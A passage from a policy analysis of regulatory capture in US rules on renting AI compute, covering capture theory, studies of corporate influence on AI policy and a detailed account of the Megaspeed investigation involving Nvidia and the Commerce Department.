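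BIS's decision in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule shows how hard it is to prove regulatory capture. Industry had protested against the rule, and policy then moved in industry's favour. But allied governments had also protested, a new administration had taken office, and people disagreed about whether the rule served the public interest. Capture is a possible explanation, but these facts don't establish it. The stalled 2024 draft rule on identifying cloud customers is even weaker evidence of capture, since rules can stall for many reasons unrelated to lobbying.

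Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent may cause researchers to miss real cases of capture, but they think false accusations are the more common problem. Their standard suits a historian better than a legislator, because Congress can guard against capture before anyone has shown that it happened.

In *Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking*, a chapter in the same book, Yackee (2013) uses "capture" only for outside control of an agency's decisions, so a company can influence an agency without capturing it. Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture from strong. Suppose a rule costs society $20 million and prevents $100 million of harm. If companies weaken it until it prevents only $50 million, the public still gains $30 million. This would be weak capture, and the rule would be worth repairing rather than repealing. If the rule prevents only $10 million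 of harm, the capture is strong, because the public would be better off without the rule.

They also distinguish capture that creates rules to keep competitors out from "corrosive" capture, which weakens rules or their enforcement. A provider that wants Chinese customers would benefit from corrosive capture, while one that wants fewer competitors might prefer stricter rules.

### Concentrated gains and scattered losses

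The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His argument relied on companies having a stronger incentive to influence rules than individual members of the public do. If a rule cost each of four large providers $40 million a year and was worth one dollar a year to each of 330 million Americans, the public would gain about twice as much as the providers lost. Yet each provider could save $40 million a year by blocking the rule, which would justify hiring lobbyists, while few people would read a 132-page regulation to gain a dollar.

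The benefits of compute-access rules are scattered in this way. Nobody can name the people a denied training run would have harmed, so no group of victims lobbies for the rule. But the theory predicts more company influence than we see. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by a huge majority, which would be hard to explain if the companies that rent out chips could get whatever policy they wanted. Members of Congress who worry about China are also an organised political force.

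The industry is also divided. In November 2025, Microsoft backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips. Nvidia opposed the bill. Cloud companies compete for scarce chips, while chip makers want as many buyers as possible.

Stigler also recommended inferring a regulation's purpose from who gains by it. Carpenter and Moss object that almost any rule makes somebody better off, so a search for winners is bound to succeed. For example, the November 2026 rule's licence exclusion for American-owned companies gives them a valuable advantage over local competitors in places like Malaysia, but that does not show whether the exclusion reflects lobbying or the fact that American investigators can subpoena an American parent company.

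### What an agency's silence is worth

Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, explained how capture can work through information. In their model, Congress pays a regulated firm for a service without knowing what the service costs to produce. If the firm's costs are $60 million but Congress pays it as though they were $100 million, the firm keeps the $40 million difference. An agency sometimes finds evidence of the true cost, which it can hide but can't forge. The firm will therefore pay the agency up to $40 million to hide the evidence.

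The agency's silence is worth more to a firm when Congress knows less about the firm's costs. If Congress already knew that costs could not exceed $70 million, the same firm could overcharge by only $10 million, and the agency's silence would be worth at most that much. Laffont and Tirole conclude that an interest group has more power when it benefits from Congress remaining uninformed.

The same reasoning applies to a cloud provider. Suppose BIS discovers that a provider has rented chips to a forbidden customer, and that the provider would lose $40 million if BIS acted on the finding. The provider could offer favours costing up to $40 million. Besides bribes, these could include a future job, political support for the agency's budget, or a promise to drop a lawsuit. Favours are usually worth less to the official than they cost the provider, because officials value a job offer less than the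 same amount of cash and both sides have to be discreet. If half the value is lost, the official would receive at most $20 million worth.

A second, separate source of information, such as an inspector from another agency or an employee who might claim a reward, could expose the breach even if the official stays silent. If the chance of this is q, the provider will pay at most (1 − q) × $40 million for that silence, because with probability q the payment will buy nothing. The official also risks disgrace or prison, valued at $10 million in the table.

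| Chance that a second source exposes the breach | Most the provider would spend | Most the favours are worth to the official | Official's expected loss | Could they strike a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40 million | $20 million | $0 | Yes |
| 25% | $30 million | $15 million | $2.5 million | Yes |
| 50% | $20 million | $10 million | $5 million | Yes |
| 75% | $10 million | $5 million | $7.5 million | No |

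The deal stops being worthwhile when q passes two-thirds. The second source makes silence less valuable to the provider and more dangerous for the official. But it has to be independent of the first. Two inspectors who read the same customer file, written by the provider, amount to one source, and a second inspector whom the provider pays may also keep quiet. In Laffont and Tirole's 1989 working paper on regulatory institutions, the choice between two possible mandates for a regulator also depended partly on how well watchdogs supervised it.

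The 1991 paper's main remedy is to reduce what companies stand to gain or lose from an agency's decisions. This conflicts with the usual advice to deter violations by raising penalties. If a provider signs an illegal $200 million contract, BIS's decision to classify the case as ordinary rather than egregious can save the provider $200 million, more than twice BIS's annual enforcement budget. Large fines are still useful, but they make it more important that no single official classifies a case alone and that BIS publishes its reasons.

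An agency may also stay silent about a violation without being offered anything. If an official discovers that a provider has served a forbidden customer for three years, reporting it would also reveal that BIS missed it for that long. A second source of information helps against this kind of silence too.

### Too much information, or too little

In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described "information capture", in which companies gain control of a regulator's decisions by overloading it with technical material. American agencies generally have to consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and courts can overturn the rule if the agency ignored an important comment. A company that submits 800 pages therefore gives the agency 800 pages to review. Public-interest groups may lack the staff to read the same pages, so the agency hears mostly from companies.

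In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI, and found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone. Comments from universities, civil-society groups, trade associations and government bodies contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length.

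This result offers limited reassurance, because Wagner's concern is the volume of material and the comparison holds length constant. Tran and colleagues also removed the reports that commenters had attached, which would make up much of that volume. A business comment with few citations may also be harder to check than one with many, because a provider can describe how its own network operates without citing anyone. Trade associations, which mostly speak for companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so firms may leave the documented arguments to their associations.

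A comment's success also depends on more than its evidence. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often discuss a comment to show a court that they read it.

With compute-access rules, a shortage of information seems the greater danger. BIS can find plenty of people to explain how a data centre works, but only the provider knows who rented which chips and when. A provider that wants to avoid scrutiny can answer questions slowly and narrowly, release only the figures that help its case, or overstate the cost of a proposed duty, as the firm in Laffont and Tirole's model does. The chip industry's public doubts about location tracking may be an example of such overstatement, if Nvidia did say privately that it could do it.

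Too much information could still become a problem once BIS starts asking for usage data. The monitoring method that Rahman and Tajdari tested would produce about 7.8 billion readings a day for 10,000 chips, and an agency without suitable software would have to ask the provider what the readings mean.

Relying on a company to interpret its own data has gone badly before. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the company's aircraft. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, lists this arrangement among the causes of the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. A cloud provider whose own staff decide which customers to report is in much the same position. The regulator sees the cases the company passes on and has no easy way to judge the others.

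### Who writes the definitions

A company can weaken a rule by influencing how its terms are defined. The November 2026 rule, for instance, leaves unclear whether its limit of about 760 H100s applies to each Chinese customer or to all of an operator's Chinese customers together. An operator with ten unrelated Chinese customers could rent out about 7,600 chips under the first reading but only about 760 under the second. At $2 per chip-hour, the extra 6,840 chips would bring in about $120 million a year.

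BIS is still taking comments on the rule, and operators have good reason to send some. They know how customers share capacity and which facilities work as one in practice, but they also know which definition of "linked" data centres would earn them $120 million. An official reading their comments may find it hard to separate technical advice from commercial interest.

Shutting companies out would cause different mistakes. For example, Nvidia's advertised speed for the H100 is double the one that counts under the rule, and an official who used it would put the limit at about 380 chips. Von Knebel concludes that regulators can't avoid learning from the industry and should concentrate on how they do it. He praises two Peruvian regulators that publish a table of the comments they received, with the reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. BIS could do the same for its threshold, and add a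 calculation of how much each proposed wording would be worth to the company proposing it.

### Shared outlook and future jobs

Officials can come to favour an industry without receiving anything from it. James Kwak, a legal scholar writing in Carpenter and Moss's book, calls this cultural capture. It can occur because officials see people in the industry as members of their own group, admire them or know them socially. The idea dates back to at least 1892, when the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission because the older it got, the more it would "take the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which later writers often cited as proof of capture, records only Olney's prediction.

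Status is probably the most important of Kwak's three channels for cloud companies. Few officials have run a cluster of 50,000 chips, and the rest may defer to an engineer who has, even on questions of law or national security. BIS is also part of the Commerce Department, which both promotes and restricts American exports, so some of its officials would want to help chip and cloud companies succeed even if they had never met anyone who works there. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, that outlook counts as capture only if companies deliberately cultivated it for their own benefit and at the public's expense.

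Companies can also offer regulators a more tangible inducement, a well-paid job after they leave office. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, describes this as an easy and legal way to win regulators over. It would also be cheap. If a provider paid a former official $220,000 a year more than the government did, the extra pay would total $1.1 million over five years, less than 3 per cent of the $40 million in the earlier example. The provider would also get the official's work during that time.

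The revolving door can also make officials stricter. In a 2006 survey of research on capture, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó wrote that an official who hopes for an industry job has a reason to please the industry, but also to master the subject and appear formidable. Von Knebel cites some studies which find that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, and others which find that commissioners who later joined the industry became more favourable to it in their last year in office.

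These findings are compatible if officials spend most of their careers building a reputation and start doing favours only when they have a particular employer in mind. In that case, officials would need the closest watching near the end of their service. American law already bars officials from working on matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating for a job, but it doesn't cover jobs they only hope to get. A long ban on joining the industry would close that gap, but it would also put off engineers whom BIS would like to recruit.

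### What researchers have found in AI policy

In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, research and civil society for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). None of the experts then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The table shows the channels of influence that the experts named most often, with examples of how a cloud provider might use them.

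| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 | Possible use by a cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Presenting smuggled chips as the problem and rented ones as a distraction |
| Direct advocacy | 13 | Meeting officials to argue for a higher threshold |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Giving free computing time to researchers who study the rules |
| Managing information | 9 | Choosing which usage figures to release |
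| Status | 7 | Treating critics who have never run a data centre as unqualified |
| Influence over the media | 7 | Supplying journalists with expert commentators |

Only one interview mentioned information overload, the route Wagner described. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about how much influence companies had. There was little enforcement to capture at the time, since neither the United States nor the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. The counts show what worried the experts in the 17 interviews, but they can't show how well any of the channels worked.

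The experts mainly feared weak rules or none. One described attempts to raise the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that companies and industry associations had hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. Several interviewees also pointed to people who had moved between government and industry, including a senior Senate aide who became a policy executive at Microsoft.

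In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) call on policymakers to treat corporate influence as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of this influence and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Ten of the articles described people moving between government and industry in prominent roles, six of them in the United States.

The researchers' count depends heavily on which articles they read. Of the 25 articles they chose from their own collection on regulation and industry influence, 40 per cent mentioned lobbying, compared with only 3 per cent of the 75 they found through a systematic search of Reuters. The coding also required a lot of judgment. Two researchers read each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 they identified no mechanism in common until they discussed the article.

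Many of the 249 instances would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, because Birhane and colleagues include cases in which a company ignored or misread existing law. Such conduct may be serious, but it does not change the law or how officials apply it. They also say that their data can't link any mechanism to a regulatory outcome. The study is best read as a list of things to look for. Nobody appears to have traced a particular change in the rules on rented compute to a particular company's efforts, and much of the evidence for that would be in private emails and meeting notes.

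### Governments that are also customers

In December 2022, the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. A government that stores its own data with a provider has a reason not to cripple that provider. If BIS threatened to cut Microsoft off from American chips, other departments would object on the company's behalf, even if it lobbied no one.

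In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) see a similar dependence in Europe. They compare the AI Act with the 2025 voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models and a set of 2019 ethics guidelines, and argue that large technology companies have become "co-stewards" of the rules. Under the code, companies design their own safety frameworks, set their own criteria for acceptable risk and document the results, while the EU's AI Office supervises. Oleart and Flores Moleón add that companies gain influence over rules as public services come to depend on their infrastructure.

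A close reading of official texts can show what role they give companies, but not who put it there. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals helped prepare the EU's AI code, according to CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* (2026), and the AI Office still assesses compliance and enforces the law. The code applies to companies that develop models, not those that rent out chips, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft do both and have all signed it. If Europe later adopts identity checks for cloud customers, it will probably ask the same companies for advice on designing them.

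A government also has power over cloud providers as their customer. It can write conditions into a contract much faster than it can pass a law, and a provider that wants a share of $9 billion has a reason to accept them. The Pentagon could buy only from providers that verify the identity of all their large customers to a set standard. That would extend identity checks to the biggest American clouds without a new regulation, but not to providers that don't sell to the government.

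Host countries have a different conflict of interest. A government that has spent years attracting data centres may be reluctant to let American inspectors discover that one of them serves forbidden customers. BIS generally needs that government's consent to inspect, so a foreign operator may gain protection from American enforcement simply by being a large investor.

### When strict rules suit the largest providers

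In May 2023, Microsoft proposed that the US government license data centres used for the most capable AI models and require their operators to know their customers. Companies rarely ask for more regulation of their own business, and critics of such proposals suspect self-interest. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws written for particular technologies tend to entrench established companies, which have the most influence over the drafting.

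Fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a small provider's revenue than a large one's, which supports part of this suspicion. Suppose a programme for checking customers costs $3 million a year in staff, software and legal advice, whatever the provider's size. For a company with revenue of $100 billion, roughly that of Amazon Web Services in 2024, this is 0.003 per cent of revenue. For a specialist cloud provider with revenue of $60 million, it is 5 per cent, which could be most of its profit. Large providers also have much of the programme already. An expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that big companies support rules that match their existing practices because only their competitors then have to spend more.

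The cost of checking each customer is a much smaller problem. A customer renting 760 H100s at $2 per chip-hour pays about $13 million a year, so a $50,000 investigation costs less than 0.4 per cent of the first year's bill. The burden on small providers is therefore mostly the fixed cost of having a programme.

Even so, few of the experts thought that AI companies were trying to use regulation to keep out competitors. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on the idea, and one expert said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. That argument is more persuasive for developers than for cloud providers. A reseller or specialist cloud can start with a few hundred chips, so a fixed cost of $3 million might well stop it.

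Dickinson would instead rely on long-established general law, such as contract, fraud and liability for harm, and rarely add new rules. This works best when an injured person can sue. If a Chinese military laboratory rented chips in Osaka, nobody could sue, because the provider would have kept its contract and any harm would fall on the public. General law therefore does not replace compute-access rules in such cases, although the warning about who drafts those rules still applies.

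Identity checks can serve the public even if they also serve Microsoft. A useful test of each requirement is whether it helps to find forbidden customers. A duty to trace the owners of any customer renting 760 chips plainly does. A licence that only a company with a large compliance department could obtain might exclude small providers without finding any forbidden customers. The exemption in the 2024 draft for providers with good security practices falls between the two, because it would have rewarded real precautions, but large companies were more likely to have the paperwork to prove them.

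It would be better to apply the duty according to how much compute a customer rents, whatever the provider's size, and to reduce the fixed cost, because forbidden customers would know to go to small providers if those were exempt. A government-run screening service could lower that cost by checking each customer's ownership once and giving every provider the same answer. Small providers would no longer need their own investigators, and the government would have a record of large customers compiled independently of the providers.

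## What happened in the Megaspeed investigation?

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. The US government has been investigating it since 2024 on suspicion that some of its chips went to China. As of 8 December 2026, prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Nvidia's top lawyer confirmed under oath that he asked Commerce Department investigators about the case in 2025, and that they resisted telling him anything. Unnamed officials told reporters that his questions led the department to hand the case to prosecutors. The department denies interfering. Nothing made public so far proves that Nvidia slowed the case, but Commerce has not explained why it left Megaspeed off its list of restricted companies even though the Treasury reportedly wanted it added.

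### How Megaspeed came under suspicion

*The powerful figures caught up in the Nvidia scandal* (Bragg, 2026) reports that Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner in 2023 and bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips over about two years. At an illustrative price of $30,000 per H100, that would be about 160,000 chips, or about 200 times the limit in the November 2026 rule on remote access. The case is a fairly easy test of detection because a buyer that large is hard to miss. A front company renting 1,000 chips through a reseller would be much harder to find.

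There were warning signs early on. Swiftdata acquired Megaspeed in November 2023. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026) reports that a congressional aide told Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, that an apparent shell company had taken over Megaspeed days before Nvidia's review and that Megaspeed had no reported revenue. Teter agreed that the review had found no red flags. Egan and Heim's proposal lists unclear funding among the signs a provider should report, but under BIS's guidance the exporter's own staff are the first to decide whether they have seen a warning sign.

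It was also unclear who ran the company. Bragg writes that Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, resigned soon after the takeover, but that employees told the Wall Street Journal she kept running the business. US officials still described her as chief executive in June 2025. According to a Taiwanese news report, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025 and that it has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. Singapore barred her from the country in February 2026, after its police concluded she had given officials inaccurate information and played down her role. A check that relied on the company's own list of managers could easily have missed her.

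The Commerce and Justice departments described the early investigation in a joint statement, which the Department of Justice (2026) published on 17 November 2026. Commerce opened the inquiry in 2024 after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026), Teter has testified that US authorities had already asked for some Megaspeed records in late 2024.

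BIS therefore became suspicious within about a year of Megaspeed becoming an Nvidia partner, but took at least another six months to visit. The two departments have not disclosed what the inspectors found.

### The approach to the investigators

Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, testified under oath on 2 December 2026 that Nvidia had contacted the investigators. According to *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, he learned in 2025 that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and two other executives had met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer. They had discussed Singapore's investigation of Alice Huang, and Teter understood that his colleagues wanted him to "find out what's going on".

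Teter spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, and then to Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who heads BIS. Kessler directed him to the enforcement officials. When he asked them about the Megaspeed investigation, they said it would be "highly unusual" to give him information about an open case.

Other details come from unnamed officials. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes at length from a New York Times report of 9 November. Teter reportedly wrote in an email to the investigators that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents were alarmed to see the name of Kessler, their superior, and some thought he had broken government procedure and might have tainted the case. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a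 timeline compiled mostly from press reports, dates the email to August 2025 and adds that the staff declined a meeting. Hours after the staff forwarded the emails to Kessler, he reportedly told them to handle the case "strictly by the book".

Commerce officials deny that anyone senior told the investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfered with their work. Teter has denied claims of intimidation and said he acted in Nvidia's interests. But when he was asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted the approach made as a favour to Alice Huang, he said that one "must consider the possibility".

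According to both the testimony and the newspaper account, Kessler spoke to Teter and referred him to the people running the case. The accounts differ on whether Kessler gave permission or only gave him a contact's name. Teter had just spoken to the company under investigation, and anything he learned could have reached it, though a chip maker may have good reasons to talk to investigators about a customer, and the New York Times noted that such conversations are not necessarily unusual. Even if Kessler meant only to redirect a caller, his staff now knew that their boss had discussed the case with the supplier. He could have avoided this by refusing to discuss an open case.

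Separately, President Trump said on 9 November 2026 that the FBI was "looking into" a matter involving Jensen Huang. Jensen Huang has acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang, whom some US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and neither the FBI nor the Justice Department had confirmed an investigation by early December.

### Why the case moved to the Justice Department

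Officials told the New York Times that Commerce's work on Megaspeed stopped suddenly in late 2025, and that the case went to the Justice Department to protect it from any suspicion of undue influence. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) also reports a pause, but at the Justice Department's request. In their joint statement, the two departments said only that Justice took the lead after the June inspection. They did not date the transfer or mention Teter's email. 吳 (2026), in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, reads the statement as presenting the handover as a normal next step in an investigation that never stopped.

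These accounts are partly compatible. Justice may have asked for the case because the email had made it risky to leave with Commerce. Agencies also often pause their own proceedings when prosecutors take over, because a second set of interviews can produce inconsistent statements that help the defence. But a pause at Commerce can delay restrictions on a company, which Commerce can impose on much weaker evidence than prosecutors need for a conviction.

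Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025, a month after the email. Its government says it received "limited information or assistance". The Washington Post reported the complaint on 12 November 2026, and Public Trust Tracker quotes it. The Justice Department's general position is not to comment on continuing investigations. The secrecy of a criminal case could explain some of the reluctance, but BIS had needed Singapore's police for the June inspection. BIS needs similar cooperation almost everywhere the November rule applies, and governments that get little in return have less reason to offer it.

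### When did Nvidia stop selling?

In the joint statement, the departments say that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list in June 2025. Teter testified that he ordered the block in October and could not recall one in June, according to *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026), a newsletter article that cites the transcript. Megaspeed's purchases averaged about $200 million a month, so four months of sales at that rate would come to about $800 million. Nobody has published the sales for those months, and the real figure could be far smaller. Nvidia's internal records should show which date is right.

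Nvidia imposed the October block because its staff could not complete a physical inspection at a site in Malaysia. The Straits Times describes this as Megaspeed denying access. In Evans's fuller account, the team was told that Malaysian authorities were carrying out their own inspection and wanted the equipment left in place. Nvidia did not tell the US government about the block, and Teter said it may not have told the server makers that distribute its products in South-East Asia. If it didn't tell them, Megaspeed might still have been able to buy Nvidia chips inside another company's servers.

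Teter also indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated inspectors failing to locate up to 50 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. How serious that is depends on how many chips the inspectors tried to find. Fifty missing from a full count of 160,000 could be a clerical error, but 50 missing from a sample of 500 would suggest that a tenth of the stock was missing.

Nvidia thus learned something in October that would have helped investigators, but it had no evident duty to tell them. When asked whether he knew of Megaspeed diverting chips to China, Teter answered, "I don't think I know that even today".

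### The dispute between the Treasury and Commerce

As of 17 November 2026, BIS had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List. The Financial Times had reported that Commerce was delaying the step, according to 吳's article. On 13 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was asked about his department's push to blacklist the company and replied, "Commerce has the pen". Three days later, President Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick but said, "He might have delayed it". Public Trust Tracker carries both remarks, which document the disagreement, but the reasons for the delay are not on the public record.

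A committee with members from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury formally decides by majority vote which companies to add to the list. Commerce chairs the committee and BIS publishes its decisions, which is presumably what Bessent meant by the pen. The committee's records would show whether anyone formally proposed adding Megaspeed, and who voted against doing so or delayed the vote.

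On 15 November, two days after Bessent's remark, the Bureau of Industry and Security released the rule on remote access. Its press release described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. Agencies often draft rules together, but they rarely announce that another body wrote a rule they issued.

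The wording could be a way for BIS to distance itself from a rule it disliked, or equally a way for the White House to reassure people that an agency under suspicion had not written the new controls. The scandal seems to have affected when the rule came out, because BIS released it six days after the New York Times report and let it take effect before taking comments. The scandal is much less likely to have produced the rule itself, since few agencies could draft and clear 132 pages in six days. BIS will decide on the licences and investigate breaches regardless of who wrote the rule.

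In their joint statement on 17 November, the departments credited Lutnick's leadership and defended their record. They wrote that under the Trump administration, prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations, and Commerce's export penalties had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration.

In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), some former officials allege "chaos", "micromanaging" and a failure to act on evidence of smuggling. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reports that dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips almost came to a standstill in 2025 and that frustrated investigators began taking cases to the FBI, according to the extract in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026).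 Responding to the earlier reports on Megaspeed, a Commerce spokesperson said the department had been "aggressively enforcing its rules" and had followed proper procedure.

The figures in the joint statement do not refute these allegations. If investigators took their cases to the FBI, prosecutions could rise even while cases stalled at Commerce. Much of the recent penalty money came from Cadence and Applied Materials, in cases that did not involve smuggled chips. But the allegations come largely from unnamed people, some of whom may have left Commerce on bad terms.

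### What Congress has found

On 4 November 2026, the Republican chairs of three House committees asked Jensen Huang to attend a closed briefing. Eight days later, senior Democrats on two other committees opened an inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Democrats are also examining whether Nvidia's contacts with the Commerce Department influenced the Megaspeed investigation, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged Commerce over its handling of restrictions on Megaspeed.

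House members questioned Jensen Huang under oath on 1 December, a day before they questioned Teter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Huang told a public Senate hearing that he was not immediately aware of the block on Megaspeed, but Teter said he had told Huang "right away". Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, accused Huang of lying. Nvidia had no immediate comment.

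The chairs of the House China and Foreign Affairs committees released Teter's transcript on 7 December. They question whether Nvidia maintained basic systems for complying with export controls (Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel*, 2026). Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December.

Teter also testified that Kessler sent him draft security conditions in early 2026, when BIS was writing the terms for selling H200 chips to China. Teter showed the draft to Chinese customers including Alibaba and ByteDance, combined their edits and, at Kessler's request, presented their position on a call with several US agencies. A congressman asked him about a reported Nvidia proposal to require certain customer checks only for purchases of $1 billion or more. Teter could not recall the final threshold,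 but said that cloud companies might have rejected the terms if they had to check smaller users in more detail.

A billion dollars buys about 33,000 H100s at $30,000 each, or a year's use of about 57,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A threshold that high would have exempted nearly every customer from those checks. The companies that the conditions were meant to constrain helped edit them at the regulator's invitation. Their role is better documented than any effect of Nvidia's email on the Megaspeed case. Still, officials can reasonably ask buyers which terms they could accept, and the January 2026 policy did require screening of remote users.

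### Which explanation fits the delay?

No charges have been brought about two years after the investigation began, and Commerce has not put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Both facts need explaining, and they may have different causes.

Deference to the criminal inquiry is the best explanation for the pause at Commerce, but it explains the missing listing less well. Prosecutors may want to avoid alerting a suspect, but agents had already interviewed Alice Huang in June 2025.

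A lack of evidence could easily explain why there are no charges. Before November 2026, Megaspeed could generally rent its chips to Chinese companies without breaking export law. If the inspectors found nearly all the chips in its data centres, prosecutors might have no crime to charge, no matter how many users were Chinese. The Entity List has a lower standard. It requires reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a company is involved in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy interests. The evidence would have to be quite weak to fail that test, and the Treasury apparently thought it was strong enough.

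Diplomacy with China might have made officials cautious. Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy H200s, and he visited China in May 2026. But prosecutors announced other cases of chip smuggling to China in November and December 2025 and March 2026, so the government was willing to publicise the problem. Megaspeed is also Singaporean, and Singapore was asking for help with its own inquiry.

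Nvidia's influence is harder to judge. The company deliberately approached the regulator, but Carpenter and Moss's test for capture also requires that this plausibly caused a shift in policy. A transfer to criminal prosecutors would be an odd result if Nvidia was trying to protect a customer, and it had stopped selling to Megaspeed by October 2025. Nvidia has a much larger interest in lenient enforcement generally than in protecting Megaspeed. Senator Richard Blumenthal has questioned whether Nvidia's donation to the White House ballroom, which rose from $5 million to $25 million in late 2025, affected later approvals of chip sales to China. There is no public evidence that the donation affected the Megaspeed case, or that Nvidia paid any official working on it.

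If dozens of cases did stall, the cause could be a general reluctance to upset Nvidia or Beijing, or it could be bad management. An email about one customer can't explain them all. The table lists records that would help distinguish between these explanations.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to prosecutors | Justice asked Commerce to stop, and to hold off on a listing | The transfer request and its date |
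| Lack of evidence | Inspectors found most of the chips in place | Serial-number results from the June 2025 inspection |
| Diplomacy | Officials postponed action around talks with China | Committee minutes and White House instructions |
| Nvidia's influence | Officials changed course after contact with the company | Logs of calls and meetings, set against the dates of decisions |
| Bad management | Cases slowed down whatever the product or company | A log of all export investigations in 2025 |

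The log of investigations would probably be the most useful evidence. If cases about machine tools and aircraft parts stalled as often as those about Nvidia chips, the most likely cause would be bad management. If only the Nvidia cases stalled, investigators could compare cases about chips suspected of going to China with those about chips suspected of going to Russia or Iran. Concern about relations with Beijing would have slowed mainly the China cases, while deference to Nvidia should have slowed them all.

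## Which technical skills do enforcement agencies lack, and who could supply them?

The main open questions about Megaspeed are who ran it, who owned it and where its chips went, and an AI researcher would be little help with any of them. Most enforcement of compute-access rules likewise needs investigators, accountants and network engineers. AI researchers are essential for only a few tasks, mainly writing technical definitions and judging what a customer was using its chips for.

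BIS is short of staff, especially engineers. Some governments have set up bodies that employ AI specialists, but those specialists mostly test models and do not appear to have checked a cloud provider's customers. Financial supervisors have more experience inspecting cloud companies, but they do it to make sure banks' computers keep working.

### The skill each task needs

| Task | Example | Who could do it | Does it need an AI researcher? |
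|---|---|---|---|
| Writing measurable definitions | Deciding when two data centres are "linked" | Lawyers working with chip and network engineers | Yes, for limits meant to restrict training |
| Reading usage records | Finding the most chips a customer had at one time | Accountants or data analysts | Rarely |
| Tracing ownership | Finding the ultimate parent of a reseller's customer | Investigators who know foreign company registries and languages | No |
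| Inspecting a data centre | Matching serial numbers to sales records | Trained inspectors, with a data-centre engineer | No |
| Judging a technical excuse | Testing a claim that a customer ran only a recommender system | Network engineers for claims about equipment | Yes, for claims about the type of work |
| Giving evidence in court | Explaining to a jury what usage logs show | A witness qualified on the disputed point | Only if the case depends on the type of work |

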